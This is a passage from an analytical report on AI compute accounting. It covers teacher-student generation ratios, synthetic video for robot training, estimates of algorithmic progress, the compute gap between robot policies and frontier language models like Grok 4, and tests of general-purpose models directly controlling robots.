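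The law also suggests how large r should be when a developer's compute budget has to cover training the teacher, running it and training the student. With a budget of 10²¹ FLOP and a student of up to about 3 billion parameters, most of the compute should go to training the teacher. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the best plan divides most of the budget evenly between training the student and running the teacher, which makes r about 1. That budget is far larger than those in the experiments, so this value of r is an extrapolation from the fitted law.

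### Robots and generated video

In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how a robot policy's success changed with the amount of generated video. They generated the video and inferred the motor commands much as NVIDIA had for GR00T N1. They then trained GR00T N1 on recorded attempts, generated attempts or both, and tested it on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

| Recorded attempts per task | Success without generated video | Success with 240,000 generated attempts |
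|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

Success rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of generated attempts. Each doubling therefore added about the same number of percentage points, and each further point took more compute than the last. Generating all 240,000 took 1,500 L40 chips 54 hours, or 81,000 chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, that is about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. (The comparison is a clean test of generation only if every policy trained for the same number of steps.)

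Each recorded attempt improved success far more than each generated one. Going from 100 to 300 recordings per task took 4,800 more recordings and raised success by 17.5 points, while 240,000 generated attempts raised it by 7.9. If success also rises with the logarithm of the number of recordings, about 1,500 more recordings would have produced the same gain as the generated attempts, or one recording for roughly every 160 generated attempts.

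Generated video helped much more when it showed something new. In another experiment, the real training data showed a humanoid only picking things up and putting them down. Jang and colleagues generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as watering flowers or opening a laptop, and success on those tasks rose from 11% to 43%. The gain was four times as large as on RoboCasa, with only 0.3% as many generated videos (700 in total). The same method raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 0% to 28.5%.

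The quality of the video matters too. According to an automatic grader, WAN 2.1, the video model used in most of these experiments, followed none of the RoboCasa instructions before fine-tuning and 77% of them afterwards, although generating a video takes practically the same compute. When Jang and colleagues trained policies on 7,000 attempts from each of several video models, the models that followed instructions and physics better tended to produce better policies.

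They also tested GR00T N1 on three real robots. The first column gives results with about a tenth to a quarter of the recordings, usually 10 to 13 per task. The second adds generated video to these, and the third uses all the recordings without generated video.

| Robot | Few recordings | Few recordings plus generated video | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
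| Franka arm, three tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 21% | 46% | 38% |

The average improved on all three robots, but the trials were small. With ten attempts at each of four tasks, the humanoid's nine-point difference could easily be chance. A simpler policy got worse at hammering with generated video, falling from 35% to 15%.

The RoboCasa results are weaker evidence about simulated data. Training on ten times as many simulated recordings raised success from 17% to 50%, but the policy was tested in the same simulator that produced them. On a real robot, the gain could be much smaller because simulated objects don't look or move quite like real ones. A proper test would fix the number of real recordings and training steps, vary the hours of simulation added, and count successes on the real robot.

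Robotics has few measurements of this kind. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and found 26 that varied the amount of data, 22 that varied model size and only one that varied compute. They conclude that performance improves as a power law in all three, with error proportional to the resource raised to a negative exponent.

The exponents in earlier work vary widely. One study that Sartor and Thompson summarise found exponents between −0.45 and −0.84 for the number of different objects and environments, so doubling that number would cut the error by 27% to 44%. It also found that this variety mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Another study, of agents and world models, found exponents for compute from −0.03 to −0.31, depending on the task and design. Ten times the compute could lower the loss by 7% to 51%, a range too wide for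 a forecast.

### Why more generation may not help

In most of these experiments, adding more data brought diminishing returns, while the choice of data made a large difference. A calculation shows why selection can matter more than volume. Suppose the quality of generated texts follows a bell curve and a grader ranks them perfectly. If the developer keeps the best tenth, the kept texts average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping only the best hundredth raises that average to 2.7 and takes ten times as much generation compute per text kept.

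If the grader's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, both gains are half as large. The best hundredth then averages 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is lower than the average for the best tenth chosen by the perfect grader. Improving the grader can therefore improve the data more than increasing generation compute tenfold.

Teachers also improve while taking less compute to run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B performs better than Qwen2.5-72B, although it came out only seven and a half months later and took about a tenth of the training compute. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so as a teacher it would need about 1/24 of the compute per token. The saving per text would be smaller, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers. A developer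 that switched to the newer model could still get better data while its r fell, but a forecaster who used r to measure data quality would predict worse data.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Experiments on generation compute are small, so forecasters might try to find its effect in estimates of algorithmic progress, which include any uncounted growth in compute.

A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates of about 3- to 4-fold a year. A newer paper that Epoch AI discusses, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained old and new designs and estimated a 2.2-fold annual reduction for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate is an extrapolation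 over five orders of magnitude.

That paper also found that some improvements help more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some apparent progress may therefore come from using old ideas in bigger runs, which would make estimates too high even if nobody used a teacher.

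*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* studies models from 2023 to 2025 and finds much higher rates. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through their compute over time. The median rate across scores is a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold because a few unusual models can determine the line. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

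Ho and colleagues used a similar method in the appendix of a 2025 paper and found a median of about 10-fold.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | Pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Small training runs, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (appendix) | 10-fold (range 2 to 400) | Least compute to reach each level |
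| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16-fold or 60-fold | Least compute to reach each level |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | Judgement based on several studies, including post-training |

The first two rows come closer to measuring progress at the frontier, and the next two measure how quickly others catch up. The figures also differ for reasons unrelated to teacher models. The catch-up scores include the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures mostly exclude it. Reasoning models also use extra compute during the tests, and developers may have trained newer models specifically for the benchmarks.

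### How much of the catch-up rate could be uncounted teacher compute

In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding distilled models from their main estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that developers will normally have existing models to learn from, so a catch-up rate should include that help. Each position makes sense for different forecasts. The post also notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results with distilled models included. This is only weak evidence that teacher models don't drive the trend, because developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled.

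A forecaster can instead ask how much r would have to rise. If compute estimates omit generation, then

corrected rate = measured rate ÷ [(1 + r at the end) ÷ (1 + r at the start)]^(12 ÷ months)

The table applies this to a measured rate of 16-fold a year, starting from r = 0. In the catch-up data, some lines with about this slope cover 29 months and others cover only about eight.

| r at the end | Corrected rate over 29 months | Corrected rate over 8 months |
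|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 | 12-fold | 6-fold |
| 4 | 8-fold | 1.4-fold |

Over the longer period, even a large rise in r leaves most of the progress unexplained. Over eight months, a large rise could matter a great deal, but r probably didn't start at zero, since developers were already using synthetic text. If r rose from 0.25 to 1, the corrected rate would be about 8-fold. These values of r are guesses based on models such as phi-4 and K2-Horizon, because the ratios for the models that determine the catch-up lines are unknown.

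The two Qwen models give a rough check. If the older model used no generated text, r for the newer one would have to be about 9 to explain the tenfold difference in compute. The newer model took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so generation would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To use that much compute, a teacher with 72 billion parameters would have to process 49 trillion tokens, about five times what K2-Horizon's pipelines produced. That seems unlikely, so most of the difference must have other causes.

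The ratio could be higher for very small models. The post's discussion mentions the 1.2-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 as an important point on one of the lines. If a 30-billion-parameter teacher wrote a tenth of such a model's training text and processed three tokens for each one kept, r would be 2.5.

The answer is very different if the teachers' training compute is also counted. If a student reaches a given score with a tenth of its teacher's compute, the two together used at least 1.1 times as much as the teacher alone. By that count, distillation has not reduced the compute needed to reach the score for the first time, and any part of the catch-up rate that depends on such teachers disappears. But a follower with access to the teacher needs only the student's compute.

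Generated data may also have contributed much more than its share of compute. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, replacing a third of the text with rewritten pages reduced the training needed by a factor of 5 to 10. At a rate of 16-fold a year, the total improvement over eight months is about 6-fold, so a switch to rewritten text could in principle explain all of it. Over 29 months, the total is about 800-fold, and the switch would leave a factor of 80 to 160 unexplained. The experiments probably overstate the effect on real models, because developers had already filtered their web text. A developer can make the switch only once, so any part of the catch-up rate that comes from it won't continue.

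## Comparing robotics with frontier language models

Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier AI models in other domains. This suggests that robotics could improve quickly, because developers could use a hundred times as much compute once they found a good use for it. But Epoch AI's comparison excluded data generation and simulation, and some robot developers rely heavily on both.

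### Where the 1% comes from

Epoch AI collected robot models from published lists, two experts' suggestions and its own database. It kept those tested on a manipulation task in the real world and could estimate training compute for 26 of them. It then fitted a trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest when they came out. The comparison group is all AI models since 2018 that ranked among the five largest at release. For 2019, this group includes AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play video games, but by 2025 it contains only language models.

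The 1% is the ratio of the robotics trend line to the frontier trend line on 6 August 2025. At the start of that month, the robotics line was at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the frontier line at 2.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the robotics line runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the ratio could be from about 0.3% to 5% even if the frontier line is exactly right.

The robotics line is also above every 2025 robot model in the dataset. Two Google systems from 2022, PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, help raise it, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Both used PaLM, then one of the largest language models in the world. Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier.

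Comparing individual models gives shares much smaller than 1%. The table compares the six robot models from 2025 with Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Robot model | Developer | Training compute | Share of Grok 4 | Pretrained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
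| V-JEPA 2-AC | Meta | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.005% | Video encoder |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² FLOP | 0.01% | Vision-language model |
| Helix | Figure | 8.8 × 10²² FLOP | 0.02% | Vision-language model |
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.03% | Vision-language model |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.1% | Vision-language model |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned for robot control | Meta | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3% | World model |

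All six figures should include the pretrained part, often called the backbone, because its parameters affect the robot's actions. Epoch AI doesn't list the backbone's compute separately, but for some models it could be nearly all of the total. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model that also outputs movements. Epoch AI gives π0.5 the same figure as its predecessor, π0. According to ameliakmichael's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog*, π0 used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and Helix uses one with 7 billion. If π0's backbone was trained on 3 trillion tokens, that alone would have taken 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. If Helix's was trained on 2 trillion tokens, that would have taken 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

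V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on even less robot data. *World Models* (2026) reports that Meta pretrained the model's video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Meta then froze the encoder and used only about 62 hours of robot video to train the part that predicts the effects of actions.

Only about 10²³ FLOP of GR00T N1.5's training compute was specific to robots, so more than four-fifths of the total came from its backbone. The leading model in Epoch AI's sample used about 0.02% as much compute for robot-specific training as Grok 4 used for all its training.

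The dataset may also be missing larger models. For most robot models, Epoch AI could not estimate compute to within a factor of about 30, so it left many out, including Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on its general-purpose Gemini model. If training that Gemini model took as much compute as Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Gemini Robotics would have used 3% of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI says it looked for larger robotics training runs up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of any.

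### The gap under four boundaries

Testing whether generation compute changes the comparison requires a robot policy that learned from generated data, and GR00T N1 is the best-documented example. The table compares it with a language model that used as much direct compute as Grok 4. xAI has not said how much generated text Grok 4 learned from, so the table assumes a generation ratio of 0.25, like phi-4's, and a teacher trained with as much compute as Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). For both models, the divided share adds one FLOP of generator training for each FLOP of generation.

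| What the figure includes | GR00T N1 | Language model | GR00T N1's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct compute | 1.4 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.028% | 3,600-fold |
| The same, plus generation | 1.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.026% | 3,800-fold |
| The same, plus a divided share of generator training | 1.9 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.025% | 4,000-fold |
| Direct compute, generation and all generator training (largest Cosmos model) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.32% | 310-fold |
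| The same, but with the whole Cosmos family | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8% | 36-fold |

The second row leaves out simulation because the simulator's hardware is unknown. If the simulator had used all 3,600 L40 chips that generated the video, at the same utilisation, its 11 hours would have used 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 6% of GR00T N1's direct compute, too little to change the gap much.

Adding generation makes the gap slightly wider, because the language model's assumed generation ratio is higher than GR00T N1's. In general,

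new share = old share × (1 + r for the robot model) ÷ (1 + r for the language model)

If the language model's r is 0.25, the robot model's r would have to be 11.5 to make the gap ten times smaller. GR00T N1's r is 0.17.

The comparison changes much only when all of the generator's compute is counted. The last row is a little unfair, though, because the total for the Cosmos family includes other models and experiments, while the language model's total includes only one teacher. If developing the teacher and its related models took five times the teacher's own training compute, GR00T N1's share would be 1.1% instead of 2.8%.

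The boundary matters even more for a smaller policy. If a policy with the same compute as π0.5 (6.1 × 10²² FLOP) learned from Cosmos video, adding the compute of the whole Cosmos family would multiply its total by about 440, and adding only the largest model's would multiply it by 50. But generating just 700 videos, as in the DreamGen experiment that taught a robot new behaviours, would add less than 0.1%. There is no sign that π0.5 itself learned from Cosmos video.

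Developers' room to scale up the policy depends on its direct compute, not on the totals in the full-cost rows. NVIDIA could use about 3,600 times as much direct compute on a successor to GR00T N1 before matching Grok 4's compute. The largest Cosmos world model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its compute could grow about 170-fold before reaching the same level. At the frontier's growth rate of about fivefold a year, the policy is about five years behind Grok 4 in compute and the world model about three. A forecaster who expects progress to come from better world models should therefore use the 170-fold figure.

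### What keeps developers from using more compute

Money doesn't seem to be what limits training compute in robotics. At the earlier estimate of about $22 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, π0.5's training compute would cost about $134,000, and a hundred times as much would cost $13 million. Epoch AI notes that many of the strongest manipulation systems come from labs that also train much larger models. It concludes that developers can't yet use more compute effectively, probably because robot data is scarce and perhaps also because of hardware limits. It expects that this unused capacity, which it calls a compute overhang, could speed up progress if those constraints ease.

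Robotics has had unused room to scale up compute for years. On Epoch AI's trend lines, frontier models used about 44 times as much compute as manipulation models in January 2018 and about 96 times as much in August 2025. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year for manipulation models and 4.9-fold for frontier models. The robotics trend is too uncertain to show that the gap widened, but robotics shows no sign of catching up. The unused room is therefore poor evidence that a rapid scale-up is about to begin.

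Epoch AI's view that data is the constraint is based on private correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary. The commentary includes a 2024 conference talk that contrasted Open X-Embodiment, one of the largest public robot datasets, with GPT-2's training data in size.

A rough calculation supports the experts. Suppose a policy with 3 billion parameters makes ten decisions a second and processes 300 tokens for each. Training once on an hour of recordings then takes 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which costs about 44 cents. If an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, collecting those recordings costs more than a hundred times as much as training on them.

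To use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of Grok 4's compute, this policy would need 26 million hours of recordings if it trained on each recording once. With 50 passes, it would need about 500,000 hours. About 250 people working full-time could record that in a year, at a cost of $26 million, which a well-funded company could afford. So robot data is scarce mainly because nobody has collected it yet, and a developer could do so in a year or two. However, 50 passes over the same recordings would improve the policy much less than 50 times as much new data would, and recordings from a single building would not prepare a robot for other people's homes.

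Developers of language models can also use more compute by making the model larger, but a robot has to react quickly, which limits the size of its model. *GR00T N1* reports that the model takes 64 milliseconds on an L40 chip to produce 16 actions. At 120 actions a second, the robot carries these out in 133 milliseconds, so a model that took about twice as long could barely keep up on the same chip. A model a hundred times as large would take more than six seconds. Faster chips would help, and developers could distil a large policy into a small one, but for now a much larger training run mostly requires more data.

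Simulators and world models can supply that data, so the table compares the cost of an hour of robot experience from each source. It assumes 35% utilisation and hourly rates of $50 for an operator and robot, $1 for an L40 and $2 for an H100.

| Source of one hour of experience | Cost | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| A person operating the robot | $50 | Almost none |
| Physics simulator, if NVIDIA ran it on 3,600 L40s | $6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
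| Small, low-resolution Cosmos model in real time | $16 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Video models used for GR00T N1 | $127 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The simulator uses the least compute, but its output still depends on people. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA recorded a few dozen demonstrations by human operators. Software split each one into segments that each involved a single object, adjusted the movements to new object positions, joined the segments and replayed the result in the simulator. It kept only the successful attempts. For pre-training, NVIDIA generated 540,000 demonstrations of essentially one kind of task, moving something from one container to another, such as from a plate to a basket. There were 10,000 for each of 54 pairs of containers.

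The video models cost more per hour than a human operator. In the DreamGen experiments, generated video also helped far less than recordings on familiar tasks, though it was much more useful for new behaviours. Cheaper generators may change the comparison. For now, scarce real-world data remains the main constraint under every boundary, because counting the compute behind Cosmos doesn't give a policy more data to learn from.

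If world models do ease the shortage, Epoch AI's dataset will omit most of the compute involved. Generating an hour of video with the models used for GR00T N1 took about 150 times as much compute as training a 3-billion-parameter policy on it once would take. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 hours of video and trains a policy on them ten times, starting from a backbone that took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Direct compute would be about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.05% of Grok 4's. Including video generation, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.6%. A forecaster who tracked only direct compute would therefore miss that the shortage had begun to ease.

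### What robots could do in early 2026

Forecasters can also look at what robots do instead of how much compute went into them. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, rated the best available robot on 14 tasks. Eleven of them involve manipulation:

| Rating | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses |
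| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

The other three tasks involve navigation, and robots already do all of them commercially or in pilot projects. Navigation tolerates small errors, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills do. An hour of simulation is therefore probably more useful for training a delivery robot than a cooking robot.

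Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck. Developers usually fine-tune a robot for one task in one setting and don't show that it works elsewhere. Laundry and bedroom tidying are exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and says the model can tidy homes outside its training data, though often not on the first try. It did nearly as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that varied real recordings can improve transfer without frontier-scale compute, since π0.5 used about 0.01% as much as Grok 4.

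More demonstrations can sometimes make up for missing hardware too. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of robot challenges says he had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. Rivière and Denain add that the company collected less than nine hours of data for most of these challenges and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

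Hardware will still limit some tasks. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one commercial robot hand has 17 tactile sensors and another has 94. The essay argues that even a perfect simulator and learning algorithm would not let present robots do everything people can. A reader objects in a comment that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so present hardware may be able to do much more than present models can make it do. Both could be true, because a remotely operated robot can clean a house without being able to do every physical job.

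The review also shows how differently Epoch AI's dataset would count competing companies' compute. 1X derives a robot's actions from a pretrained video model, so all of that model's training would count. SkildAI pretrains on huge numbers of simulations, and the compute for running them would not count. Generalist AI uses a large collection of real recordings, which took people's time but little compute. If 1X and SkildAI used the same total compute, 1X could appear to have used far more.

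### Robots controlled by frontier models

Robotics might also advance without anyone scaling up robot models. In the August 2026 article that gives the backbone sizes, ameliakmichael argues that better vision-language models currently do little for robots, because small ones can already recognise objects and follow instructions. But a frontier model that was capable enough might control a robot itself, build much more realistic simulators, or work out from ordinary video how a robot should move. Any of these could bypass the slow collection of robot data, so forecasts based on robot scaling trends might be too pessimistic.

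The article also gives reasons for doubt. Frontier models may need the same real-world data as other models, and coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics research, although they are useful in neighbouring fields.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility at Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*. They gave general-purpose models control of a simulated robot arm for kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose each movement of the gripper themselves, they completed 0% to 5.5% of the tasks. The models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a pretrained robot policy that proposed each movement, but still did worse than MolmoAct alone. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, some of the strongest models sometimes succeeded.

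Berman and colleagues gave the models a marker they could move over the camera image to identify an object and get its distance. On ten of the tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, from 6% to 32%. This required no new robot data or further training, so part of the model's difficulty was locating objects rather than a lack of experience with robots.

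Speed is a bigger problem for robots that have to balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce one every few seconds. They paused the simulation while the models generated each command, so their results for direct control are a best case. Even with these pauses, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

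Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, is more optimistic about newer models that Berman and colleagues did not test, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Isola cites recent demonstrations but accepts that language models are slow, may be unreliable, and still control robots far less well than purpose-built systems do. Isola thinks the main change would be how quickly robots everywhere could improve. A model running in a data centre could control many kinds of robot after only a software update, so companies would not have to develop a new model for each.

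If this happened, the compute gap could suddenly disappear, because Epoch AI would count all of the frontier model's training compute, just as it gives PaLM-SayCan the same figure as PaLM. If someone used Grok 4 to choose a robot's movements in a real manipulation test, the largest figure in the robotics dataset would rise from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though nobody had trained anything new and the robot might still fail most of its tasks.

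The opposite could happen if a frontier model wrote a control program or trained a small policy and then played no part in running the robot. Its parameters would not directly affect the robot's actions, so Epoch AI's rule would probably count only the small policy, or nothing if the model had written a control program. The robot might work much better than one that Grok 4 controlled directly, yet have a far lower compute figure. To forecast this kind of progress, it would be more useful to track how often each new generation of general-purpose models completes manipulation tasks, with and without help from a pretrained policy.
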